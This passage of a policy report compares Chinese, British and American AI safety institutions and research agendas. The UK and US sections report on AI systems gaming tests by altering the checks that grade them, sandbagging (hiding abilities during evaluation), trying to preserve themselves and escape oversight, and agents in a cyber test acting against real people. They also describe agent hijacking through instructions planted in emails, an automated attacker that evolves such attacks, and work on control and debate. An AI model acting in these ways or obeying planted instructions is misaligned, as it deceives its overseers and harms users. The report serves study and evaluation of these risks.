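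*Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026), from Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, lists eight founding institutions: Tsinghua and Peking universities, Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, and two industry ministry bodies, the China Center for Information Industry Development and CAICT.

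In mid-2025 Singer and colleagues could find no separate staff, research teams or budget for the network, and its website seemed to exist only in English. Its Chinese name puts "development" before "safety" (*anquan*), the reverse of the English order. The network structure lets Beijing avoid choosing a favourite among rival institutions.

CnAISDA was still active in July 2026, when it held a closed meeting on frontier AI and critical infrastructure for more than 70 people, including visitors from Britain and the United States. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua and the most outspoken senior Chinese scientist on extreme risks, opened the meeting. In 2024 he told a Shanghai audience that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". He helps to convene the dialogues that produced the five red lines used by Shanghai AI Laboratory, so his concerns have reached the laboratory's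 roadmap. At the 2026 meeting he divided the risks into misuse, loss of control over long tasks, and the erosion of people's thinking, and presented his team's work on automated evaluation.

Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, runs a separate city-level body, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Its ForesightSafety Bench covers risks from agents, robots and AI used in science, as well as catastrophic risks. Graylin and colleagues describe a division of labour in which Shanghai builds the testing infrastructure while Zeng's group and Tsinghua decide which risks to test for and why. The groups' outputs fit this description reasonably well, though the laboratory also writes about risk and Yao's team also builds tests.

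A scientist's views can be only loosely tied to his institution's work. Huang Tiejun, BAAI's chairman, was writing in 2015 about machines that surpass the human brain, and in 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on models more powerful than GPT-4. By 2025 he was arguing for faster work on defences rather than slower progress. Yet BAAI has not become a major producer of safety research.

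### CAICT and the companies' promises

CAICT connects the safety network to industry by working closely with companies. In March 2026, CAICT and Tencent's cloud business published practical guidelines for securing agents, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites. CAICT's tests cover outputs ranging from those that could hurt China's image to advice on making dangerous chemicals.

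In December 2024 the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a consortium guided by the industry ministry, published safety commitments signed by 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. They closely follow the pledges that developers from several countries made at the Seoul summit that May to set risk thresholds and say what they would do if a model crossed one. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, a commentary in AI Frontiers by Singer and the same colleagues, reports that CnAISDA reissued the commitments in July 2025 with slightly more on frontier risks and international cooperation. DeepSeek did not sign the second version.

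The commentary also says that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul pledges had fulfilled them, and that compliance was patchy elsewhere too. The domestic commitments therefore show which ideas Chinese companies will endorse in public, but are poor evidence of research. The ministry has kept up its interest, and SESEC's *China’s Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance 16th Plenary Meeting in 2026* lists a ministry official and CAICT's president among those present in February 2026.

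### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in 2025. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, and eight more joined soon afterwards. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) describes an intergovernmental body with a council and a secretariat. Most members are in Asia, Africa and Latin America, and no major Western democracy has joined. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that President Xi Jinping called it a response to the Global South.

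WAICO's three priorities are helping developing countries build AI capacity, matching suppliers of AI with countries that need it, and supporting the United Nations. The agreement mentions reducing risk, but safety research is not one of the three. Graylin and colleagues think China intends WAICO to compete with the UN's work on AI, even though much of what WAICO offers would complement that work.

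WAICO seems unlikely to replace CnAISDA, though it may well become China's main platform for AI diplomacy, as the newsletter Geopolitechs predicted. Governments join WAICO, whereas CnAISDA links Chinese research institutions with foreign safety institutes. CnAISDA held its meeting on critical infrastructure two days after the signing and, according to Tsinghua's account, will continue to represent China in exchanges with those institutes.

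### Shared questions or a voice abroad

The case that China's safety institutions exist mainly to give the country a voice abroad is strongest for CnAISDA and WAICO. CnAISDA was created after foreign institutes had formed a network without China, and it had an English website before it had any visible staff. Singer and colleagues think the government's support probably comes mostly from its wish to take part in global discussions.

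Conditions in China support the same reading. Regulators still think of safety mainly as information control, according to Graylin's contacts at the 2026 conference, and leading developers generally treat it as compliance. Several developers blamed American chip controls, saying that laboratories short of computing power have less to spare for testing. This may be true, but the developers also have an obvious interest in making that argument.

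Shanghai AI Laboratory's work is the best evidence that Chinese and Western researchers pursue the same questions. Its roadmap uses the same methods as Western laboratories, and its 2025 tests of dangerous capabilities ran on Inspect, software written by Britain's AI Security Institute. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, noticed that the risks tested and the methods used had moved closer to British and American ones. In February 2026, the laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI updated the risk framework behind those tests.

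The scientists also aren't speaking mainly to foreigners. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* draws mostly on Chinese-language sources, many of them speeches given in China and not promoted in English. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects more such warnings, though MIRI is an American advocacy group and chose them to support its argument.

Each reading is right about some of the institutions. The laboratory, Yao's team and Zeng's institute do research that a British evaluator would find familiar, while CnAISDA and WAICO mostly do diplomacy. Diplomacy and research can also support each other, since a scientist who represents China abroad has more influence at home.

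Observers disagree most about loss of control. Graylin found it largely absent from developers' priorities and expects proposals built around it to fail. Triolo, who attended the same conference, considered Xi's remarks on safety groundbreaking and thought Chinese thinking had begun to move beyond public safety and social stability. The two were partly describing different people, since Graylin also says that some safety institutions are paying more attention to loss of control.

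The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which Zeng and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led, takes a middle position. It puts crime, false information and failures in critical systems first because they already cause harm. It treats catastrophic risks, including loss of control, as poorly understood, but still recommends that developers test for dangerous capabilities before release and set thresholds in advance. CAICT, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and Tencent all contributed, although the report does not commit them to its conclusions.

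## Reading the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda

Britain's priorities are easier to find than China's, because the AI Security Institute has put most of them in one document. AISI published *Our Research Agenda* on 6 May 2025, and its blog listed no newer version as of late October 2026. The agenda has an entry for almost every research team, and most entries describe the problem, the question the team wants to answer, its methods and its plans. Readers can therefore learn what the institute's staff do, which is hard to work out from TC260's Framework.

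The institute chooses topics by asking whether a risk could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, whether the most advanced AI makes it much worse, and whether a government research body is the right one to work on the remedy. Many of the Framework's entries would fail at least one of these tests. Careless data labelling, for example, affects developers of every size, and they can fix it themselves.

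### Six areas of risk

| Research area | What the institute wants to know | How it tries to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | Whether models help skilled attackers, or let unskilled people attack at all | More than 80 automated tests by May 2025; sessions in which experts push a model to its limits |
| Dual-use science | Whether models' scientific skill could also help someone do harm | The agenda gives no details |
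| Criminal misuse | Which crimes models make easier than the internet already does | Requests for criminal help, put to many models |
| Autonomous systems | Whether models could escape human oversight, and whether they are inclined to | Tests in mock computer systems; fault analysis borrowed from nuclear power and aviation |
| Societal resilience | What goes wrong when a whole society relies on AI | Data on use, interviews, case studies |
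| Human influence | Whether models can manipulate people or win their affection | Laboratory studies with volunteers; surveys |

The gap in the table could mislead readers who compare agendas by page count, because the institute has studied AI models' chemical and biological capabilities but left the subject out of its agenda. It tested models for these capabilities as early as May 2024 and published two studies of biological AI models on 26 October 2026. It says the sensitivity of its work prevents it from publishing its full methods and objectives.

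To test whether models would help with crime, the institute worked with other parts of government to write questions asking for technical help. Some were plainly criminal, such as how to embezzle from a company without the auditors noticing, and others could have had an innocent purpose. Staff reworded the questions to make a larger set, put them to a range of models, and had another language model grade each answer as a refusal, an unsubstantial answer or a substantial one. AISI acknowledges that these tests covered only text, allowed one exchange per question and measured only compliance. Many substantial answers would suggest weak refusal training, but they would not show how much the models help criminals. To measure that uplift, the team planned separate studies comparing people using a model with people using internet search.

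The autonomous systems team breaks a worrying ability into smaller ones. To test whether a model could copy itself across the internet, it wrote 50 tasks, each covering part of the process. A model that cannot complete the whole process may still pass many of the tasks, so the scores give some warning. The team also studies what models are inclined to do, such as whether they try to preserve themselves or get round restrictions. It is particularly concerned about sandbagging, in which a model hides an ability during a test, because developers might then introduce safety measures too late. The tests can themselves be dangerous. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the tighter rules that followed an incident in which agents in one cyber test acted against real people.

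The human influence team studies deliberate persuasion, steering that users don't notice, and one-sided emotional bonds with chatbots. The last is close to TC260's entry on emotional dependence on lifelike machines. In one British experiment, a player has to work out another player's gender by chatting, while the other player has been told either to lie or to be honest. An AI system can take either role, so the researchers can study how well it lies and detects lies without exposing volunteers to harm.

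Societal resilience was new in 2025 and was the least developed area in the agenda. It covers people relying too heavily on AI, markets becoming unstable when many agents interact, job losses, and AI faults in critical infrastructure. These resemble the Framework's derivative risks, but AISI proposed to collect evidence on how fast each risk is growing before recommending remedies.

### Making the tests more reliable

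Two teams work on measurement itself. One, the science of evaluation team, believes AI testing has immature tools, little agreement on methods and careless data analysis. It checks the institute's own claims as well as other people's.

Small samples are one difficulty. Suppose a model completes a long task in seven of ten attempts. Its true success rate could plausibly be from about 40 to 90 per cent, and further attempts take time and money. The team addresses this with a hierarchical Bayesian model, a statistical method that treats tasks as members of families. If the same AI model succeeds about half the time on similar tasks, the estimate for this one moves from 70 per cent towards 50, and the range of plausible values narrows. The shift is larger when there are fewer attempts. The institute has since published a version of the method called HiBayES.

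The other team tries to get the best performance out of a model before anyone tests it. It writes better prompts, adds tools and sometimes trains the model further, because a determined attacker would do the same. A 2026 AISI study found that standard tests limit how much computing power an agent may use, and that raising the limit changed which tasks agents could solve and how fast the field appeared to be advancing. Low scores on older tests may therefore be due as much to the limit as to the model's abilities.

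The institute gives away much of its testing software, including Inspect, which Shanghai AI Laboratory has used. It also works with foreign institutes on common methods. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members of the institutes' network, including the United States but still not China, and announces the network's first guidance document.

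### Safeguards, control and alignment

Three teams work on remedies. The safeguards team tests defences against misuse, mostly by attacking them. Its AgentHarm benchmark, published in 2025, showed that leading models often complied with requests for malicious multi-step tasks even when nobody had tried to trick them. The team also studies attacks by outsiders, such as poisoned training data and hidden instructions.

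Open-weight models are a harder case because users can remove the safety rules. The British agenda treats it as an open question whether any workable remedy exists. One candidate is to remove dangerous material from the training data, so the model never learns it. In October 2026 AISI reported that such filtering was effective and selective in open-weight protein models, but might not survive further training by a user.

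The control team aims to prevent AI systems from causing severe harm even if their goals do not match what people intended. AISI's *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* (March 2025) explains why the institute also needs an alignment team. Control becomes unreliable once AI systems are so capable that their work is too hard for people to check, so systems beyond that level must not attempt harm in the first place.

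### How the Alignment Team works

AISI's Alignment Team published its own account the day after the agenda came out. It starts from the view that no known technique is reliable for systems beyond AGI.

The team takes a promising proposal for aligning AI and drafts a safety case for it, which is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power also write safety cases. Each claim in the team's draft depends on smaller claims that need evidence or proof, and some have neither yet. The team tries to turn each of these gaps into a question that a specialist in an existing field can answer without understanding the whole argument. The field might be game theory or complexity theory, which studies how much computation a problem requires. The institute seeks out and funds such specialists, including many who have never worked on AI alignment.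 Researchers also run experiments to check whether the theory's assumptions hold for real models.

This procedure is meant to coordinate researchers. Which problem is most useful depends on what everyone else is doing, and researchers who cannot see the whole picture tend to choose problems that are elegant or easy to test. The team thinks the problems already identified are enough for ten times as many theorists to work on alignment.

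The institute's research agenda targets honesty first. People could ask an honest AI system whether a plan would cause harm, but a deceptive one could hide the facts they need to keep it safe. Honesty is also easier to define than good values. The team first examined debate, a method in which developers train AI systems on a game that honest and accurate answers are supposed to win. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, led the 2018 paper that proposed debate, which probably helps explain the choice.

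The debate sketch has four main claims, and each has a known weakness:

1. **The systems have learned to play the game well.** A model might avoid trying certain moves during training, so that training never changes how it uses them.
2. **The game rewards correct answers if the players are good.** A dishonest player may be able to make an argument too tangled to refute.
3. **The system behaves much the same after release.** New situations could bring out dishonesty that training never corrected.
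4. **Correct answers most of the time are enough.** In high-stakes work, one wrong answer could be a disaster.

### A problem worked through: tangled arguments

The weakness in the claim about correct answers is the "obfuscated arguments" problem. In a debate, one system, the prover, defends an answer by breaking it into smaller claims. Its opponent attacks one of them, the prover breaks that claim down in turn, and they repeat this until a claim is small enough for a person to judge. If the answer is wrong, at least one of the smaller claims must be wrong, so an honest opponent should win by attacking a wrong claim at each step.

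Suppose, though, that the prover supports a false answer with 1,000 small claims, only one of them false, and that finding the false one takes an enormous calculation. The opponent can only guess, and a guess will be wrong 999 times in 1,000. The judge cannot accept the opponent's claim that there must be an error somewhere, because a dishonest opponent could say the same about a true answer.

AISI states the problem in terms of complexity theory. A dishonest prover can build such an argument in polynomial time, but an honest one would need exponential time to refute it. Polynomial time grows like a fixed power of the problem's size *n*, for example *n*², and exponential time grows like 2ⁿ. If *n* is 100, *n*² is 10,000 steps and 2ⁿ is about 1.3 × 10³⁰. At a billion steps a second, the dishonest prover would finish in a hundred-thousandth of a second, and the honest one would need about 40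 trillion years. Training by debate could therefore reward deception.

The team's proposed remedy is prover-estimator debate, in which the opponent gives each claim a probability instead of having to find the false one. The prover then has to show where a probability is wrong. A prover gains nothing by hiding an error that it cannot locate either.

This works only if the argument is stable, meaning that small mistakes in the probabilities do not overturn the conclusion. An argument in which 1,000 independent steps must all be true is unstable, because it has about a 37 per cent chance of being true if each step is 99.9 per cent likely, but only about a 14 per cent chance if each is 99.8 per cent likely.

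The team turns the gap in the safety case into questions for theorists and experimenters. In several settings, theorists have proved "threshold theorems", which show how to turn an unstable computation into a stable one. The team asks for similar theorems about arguments in ordinary language, which a complexity theorist could work on without having any opinion about whether AI is dangerous. It also asks theorists whether the prover could work with less accurate probabilities, and experimenters whether tangled arguments appear in real AI debates.

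A solution would still not make debate safe by itself. AISI expects that theory would then guarantee correct answers to all but a small fraction, ε, of questions. If ε is one in 10,000, a system that answers a million questions will get about a hundred wrong. Random mistakes might be tolerable, but a capable and deceptive system might be able to choose which questions to get wrong.

One reader who commented on the team's post did not expect debate to succeed, but thought many of the problems were worth solving because other approaches to alignment need the answers too. The same reader doubted that every problem can be defined before it is solved, since fully describing how human judges go wrong, for example, might be as hard as alignment itself. A reply from the institute's side suggested the more modest approach of assuming that judges are wrong about some small, unknown share of questions,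 and designing the debate to report uncertainty whenever errors of that size could change the answer. That seems sensible, though it still assumes a limit on how often people are wrong.

Developers have begun to adopt the vocabulary of safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration and concedes that matching aviation's rigour will be difficult.

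### The Alignment Project

The institute pays outside researchers to work on such problems through the Alignment Project, which it launched in July 2025 with more than £15 million. In its call for applications, *The Alignment Project*, AISI asked how to prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they attempt them, and how to design systems that do not attempt them.

AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, from February 2026, reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals, and 60 projects won funding, roughly one application in thirteen. AISI's project website puts the first round at over £27 million for more than 60 projects, with grants of £50,000 to £1 million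 and an average of about £450,000. Researchers can also receive computing power and advice from the Alignment Team.

The winners come from fields such as mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying the theory of incentives to AI systems, including the question of what a system should remember and forget. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are working on a training method whose results follow a known probability distribution, which could make it easier to predict what kind of model it will produce. LawZero, a non-profit, is building an AI system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another, trained to have as little agency as possible, checks them.

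These choices fit the team's method only loosely. The economics project brings a new field to alignment, as the team hoped, but LawZero's project is a complete research programme of its own. LawZero's founder, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board.

The money comes from governments, charities and companies. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists Australia's AI Safety Institute, Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic among the funders, and puts OpenAI's contribution at £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. Canada's AI Safety Institute, which has the same abbreviation (CAISI) that the American centre used, also takes part. No American or Chinese government body is on the list. AI companies are helping to pay for research into the faults of their own products,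 although the institute runs the selection process.

In February the institute promised a second round of the Alignment Project for the summer of 2026. It later said on its website that a similar programme was unlikely that year, though other academic grants would follow. The project is therefore firm evidence of what Britain funded in 2025 and 2026, but weaker evidence of a lasting commitment.

### What changed with the name

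The AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, according to a note on AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. The government said at the time that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and neither is a research area in the agenda published in May. In its review of the year, AISI described the new name as reflecting a "more focused remit".

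Most of the institute's research continued after it was renamed. In 2024 it was already running cyber, chemical and biological tests and planning to write safety cases about loss of control. In April 2025, after the renaming, it awarded grants for "systemic" AI safety, which it had advertised in October 2024, to 20 winners. Alignment research continued and gained its own fund. The institute also kept working on political influence, and its human influence team has studied whether chatbots mislead voters. The change affected research on algorithmic discrimination most.

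### Best practice without legal force

AISI's statement of 12 October, *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), is the closest thing to a revision of the agenda. It followed a September speech in which the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, committed Britain to work towards principles and standards for the most capable AI. The institute argues that recent progress has outpaced several of the practices companies use to manage risk, and that dangers now appear earlier, while a model is still in development. Testing a finished model just before release would come too late for those dangers.

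In the statement, AISI identifies the practices and controls it thinks developers most urgently need and invites developers to help work out the details. The results could later contribute to formal technical standards, much as TC260's Framework contributes to Chinese ones. AISI says it does not want to impose requirements, and it has neither the power to do so nor inspectors like the CAC's.

The research is also vulnerable because the institute cannot legally compel companies to share their models and depends on their goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. In September, Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed reports that both companies might keep new models from the institute. If they did, an agenda built around testing the most advanced systems would suffer badly. The House of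 Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of statutory powers over access among the gaps in British policy.

The institute's warnings have become more urgent. In a letter of 29 November, it told the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though it stressed that this was highly uncertain. Burnham read this out to MPs at a hearing (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). He then proposed four principles for international talks: human control, transparency about risks, independent verification of developers' safety work, and using AI for good. He suggested that the independent experts might work inside the companies, which would give them better access than the institute can now demand.

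## Reading the US agenda

The United States has no counterpart to the British agenda, so a reader has to piece American priorities together from a page listing six tasks, a White House plan, a set of slides, two executive orders and a testing framework that the White House has not published. These are easier to follow in rough date order, because the main centre involved has had three names since 2023.

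### From safety institute to standards centre

The US AI Safety Institute published its strategy in May 2024. Its three goals were to advance the science of AI safety, spread safe practices, and support the institutions and coordination the work needed. By early 2025, according to NIST's list of the centre's publications, the institute had worked with its British counterpart to test a model before release and had issued a second draft of its guidelines on preventing misuse.

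Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the institute as CAISI in June 2025 and gave it a new mandate. SSTI, an American non-profit that follows innovation policy, reproduces its six tasks. In shortened form, they are:

1. Write guidelines on measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry develop voluntary standards.
2. Make voluntary agreements with developers, and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security.
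3. Assess American and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign AI, and the state of international competition.
4. Look for security flaws, backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' systems.
5. Develop and run tests with other departments and the intelligence agencies.
6. Represent American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad, and secure American dominance of international standards.

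The guidelines, evaluations and work with other agencies continue what the Safety Institute was doing. The attention to rivals and foreign regulators changed most.

Under the mandate, evaluations are to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The word "demonstrable" matters more to researchers than the change of name. A tester can demonstrate that a model finds flaws in software, but it is much harder to demonstrate that a future system would deceive its overseers, which is the problem that Britain's Alignment Team works on. The word therefore excludes most of that team's subject without mentioning it. What counts as demonstrable may be changing, however, since agents acted against real people during a British cyber test.

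President Trump changed the vocabulary again on 29 September 2026, with an order that the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes as replacing the term "artificial intelligence". Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition. The centre then became CAISSI, but NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the same six tasks as before, with "SI" in place of "AI". The only other notable difference is that the 2025 text twice named NIST's Information Technology Laboratory as a partner, while the new one refers to NIST organisations and staff in general.

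Agencies have also been changing old pages. Friesen (2024), *What is Super Intelligence?*, an explainer on NASA's website, is dated two years before the order that introduced the term in its title. Anyone comparing American texts by date should therefore check when an agency last edited them.

### The Action Plan and the five focus areas

On 23 July 2025, the White House released *America's AI Action Plan*, which recommends more than 90 actions. More than 25 of them name NIST, according to slides that NIST (2026) prepared for its outside advisers on 27 March. The plan lists what agencies "should" do, and the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, points out that this does not legally bind them.

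The Safety Institute could have written several of the recommendations, under which NIST would support the science of evaluating models, keep national security tests up to date and write guidance for agencies that test their own systems. Others are clearly political. Under one, NIST would remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework, the voluntary guidance that Haynes Boone compared with the first Chinese Framework. In March 2026, NIST still listed this revision as future work.

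A search of the slides for "alignment" gives a false match. The plan calls for NIST to evaluate Chinese models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship", which concerns political content, not what British researchers mean by the word.

The slides also give CAISI five focus areas:

- supporting the spread and adoption of AI in the US economy
- shaping the international environment so that other countries adopt American AI
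- tracking strategic competition between the United States and China on AI
- supporting the secure deployment of American AI
- protecting American AI from adversaries

Two of the five entries in the US agenda concern adoption, and the British agenda has no entry for tracking a rival. The two agendas overlap most obviously on secure deployment, and CAISI's staff have done a surprising amount of research under that heading.

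### What a testing agreement allows

CAISI has no power to require developers to provide models, so it depends on agreements with them, as Britain's institute does. The US Safety Institute signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026. According to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the new agreements cover testing before release, assessment afterwards and joint research, and CAISI renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit Lutnick's directives.

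According to the March slides, such a memorandum gives CAISI privileged access to models before and after release. CAISI shares its results with the developer in confidence, so that the developer can improve its safeguards. The developer also waives its terms of service. This waiver matters because those terms usually forbid users to try to break a model's safety rules, which security testers have to do.

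CAISI gets private benchmarks and data from outside groups through separate research agreements. The slides mention METR, which evaluates AI agents, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, the RAND research institute, Carnegie Mellon University and others, as well as more than 290 organisations that take part through a consortium. CAISI also chairs the TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) taskforce, whose members include the National Security Agency (NSA) and the departments of energy, defence and homeland security.

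The agreements produce little public evidence about American models because the results are confidential. They probably also limit how frank CAISI can be, since a company that dislikes its treatment can leave.

### Attacks on agents

The US agenda continues the Safety Institute's work most clearly in its research on agent hijacking, in which hidden instructions in a message or file take over an agent. TC260 also lists this risk, which was the first danger to the company email agent in its Framework's worked example.

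Staff built a replica of Google's office suite and used language models to fill it with thousands of realistic files. They could then plant an instruction in an email and see whether an agent working through the inbox followed it. They published their first experiments in January 2025, five months before the renaming, and CAISI has since released an improved version of the code.

CAISI then built an automated attacker, because fixed tests often make a model look safer than it is. If an attack works 2 per cent of the time, a test that tries it once on each task will measure a 98 per cent resistance rate. An attacker who can make 50 independent attempts has about a 64 per cent chance (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) of succeeding at least once, and one who learns from each failure will do better.

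The automated attacker learns through evolutionary search, which keeps the most promising attempts, varies them and tries again. CAISI can then measure how much of this effort it takes to break a particular model, which is more informative about security than a pass rate. The centre can also use this measure to compare models from different countries, and according to the slides, Chinese models were much easier to hijack.

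Other work on agents is more like standards-making. NIST's list describes the AI Agent Standards Initiative as a way to ensure that people adopt agents with confidence and that agents act securely for their users and work with one another. CAISI also asked the public for information on agent security and received about 400 submissions. It asked about threats specific to agents, gaps in ordinary cybersecurity, and ways to restrict and monitor what deployed agents can reach. Britain's control team also works on restricting and monitoring agents, but it assumes that the agent itself may be hostile, while CAISI's request was about security.

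In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, CAISI studied agents that try to raise their scores by illegitimate means. For example, an agent asked to repair a program might alter the test that checks the repair. This is a misalignment problem because nobody has attacked the agent, but the slides list the study under securing agent systems.

### Guidance on measurement

CAISI has also written a series of documents on how to test models. NIST AI 800-2, a draft from early 2026, covers how to make automated evaluations valid, transparent and reproducible. NIST AI 800-4 covers monitoring models after release.

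NIST AI 800-3 argues that evaluators should state the statistical model behind their results. Otherwise, two evaluators can report the same score and mean different things by it. For example, a model that answers 80 of 100 questions correctly has scored 80 per cent on those questions, and repeating the test will show how steady that score is. If the questions represent a larger class of problems, the score is only an estimate of the model's accuracy on that class, which could plausibly be anywhere from about 72 to 88 per cent. The British institute's HiBayES method addresses a closely related problem.

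The centre's latest draft is NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), the guide to measuring uplift. That word needs care too. The British agenda uses "uplift" for the help that a model gives to criminals, but when NIST advertised for collaborators in December 2025, it listed "uplift studies" as a way to measure gains in productivity. The experiments are much the same, but the British government might fund them because it fears misuse, and the US government because it hopes for commercial gains.

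### Reports on Chinese models

CAISI now regularly assesses Chinese models, a practice its slides call "rapid-fire evaluation". It examined several DeepSeek models in 2025 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. It then assessed Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, which were released in June and August. The reports cover the models' capabilities, and some of the work also covers how easily attackers can manipulate them and whether they repeat the Chinese government's account of events.

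CAISI can produce these reports partly because the developers publish the models' weights. It can download and test an open-weight model without an agreement, and it owes the developer no confidentiality. As a result, apart from joint work with Britain's institute, the model assessments on NIST's list since the renaming are about Chinese systems, although the centre also tests American ones. Counting publications would therefore exaggerate how much of its effort goes into Chinese models.

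It is debatable whether this counts as safety research, because its purpose is largely to inform the government about a competitor. But the tests that show how far a Chinese laboratory has progressed also show the cyber capabilities of models that anyone can now download, and a British evaluator would want to know that too.

### The June 2026 order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. Much of the order concerns the defence of government computers, but its third section deals with new models. That section gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency two tasks to complete within 60 days.

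One task under the executive order was to create a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models cross it. The other was to design a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, whom the government helps to choose. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that an earlier draft asked for 90 days. The order says that none of this may be interpreted as a compulsory licence.

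The framework was ready by early August, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. The White House had still not released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that the NSA's deputy director would not say which companies were taking part.

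The order does not mention CAISI, and it includes the Commerce Department only as one of the offices to consult, through NIST's director. Just over two months earlier, CAISI had described itself in slides as the government's "central hub" for testing models. The order does not change CAISI's mandate, and the centre may still contribute through TRAINS, but an intelligence agency is now responsible for the most consequential judgement about a model's hacking ability.

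This probably pushes CAISI's own research towards biology and chemistry, the security of agents, and methods of measurement, which the NSA has less reason to take over. The order's threshold concerns only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not be "covered". That risk is still part of CAISI's mandate.

Secrecy also limits scientific scrutiny. Officials may share the classified results with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but nobody else can check how good the benchmark is. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), which proposes ways to strengthen the order, objects to relying on faith in institutions instead of evidence that others can verify.

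Responsibility for standards may move as well. In October the president announced a Super Intelligence Force after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, may let industry leaders set up their own body to write safety and security standards. That body's work would overlap with the first task in CAISI's mandate.

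### NIST's laboratories, the NSF and DARPA

CAISI is a small part of NIST. NIST's Information Technology Laboratory does related work, which it still describes in older language as changing how people measure the "trustworthiness" of AI. One of its programmes, Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI, helps organisations judge the good and bad effects of the systems they use. Another tests generative AI in text, images, video and code, including deepfakes. In July 2026 NIST added an evaluation platform that grades models on data unavailable elsewhere (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Keeping test data private makes it harder for developers to train on the answers.

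Two NIST grants show how the reasons for funding have changed. When NIST gave Carnegie Mellon $6 million for a centre on testing AI, its announcement quoted President Biden's Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI. A later award to MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the government, created centres for "AI economic security". In the announcement of that award, NIST's acting director, Craig Burkhardt, spoke of removing barriers to innovation and making high-value products more efficiently. NIST's consortium of outside organisations, which began as the AI Safety Institute Consortium, now also concentrates on innovation and adoption, according to NIST, although its six task groups still work on measurement and evaluation.

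The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds most kinds of university science, calls itself a major federal funder of the field. NSF's *Super Intelligence* cites American leadership and economic competitiveness as reasons for the spending. *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure* (Kelley, 2026) reports that NSF's newest centre will give researchers more computing power. Safety researchers can benefit from that too, but it does not direct them to any particular problem.

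The Action Plan contains the strongest official commitment to alignment-related research. It recommends a programme on interpretability, control and resistance to attack, led by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the military, together with CAISI and the NSF. These subjects are also core ones for Britain's institute and Shanghai AI Laboratory. IFP, which costed the tasks the plan gives CAISI, estimates that even with somewhat more funding the centre would lack the capacity to collaborate with DARPA.

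### Which topics left and which changed their label

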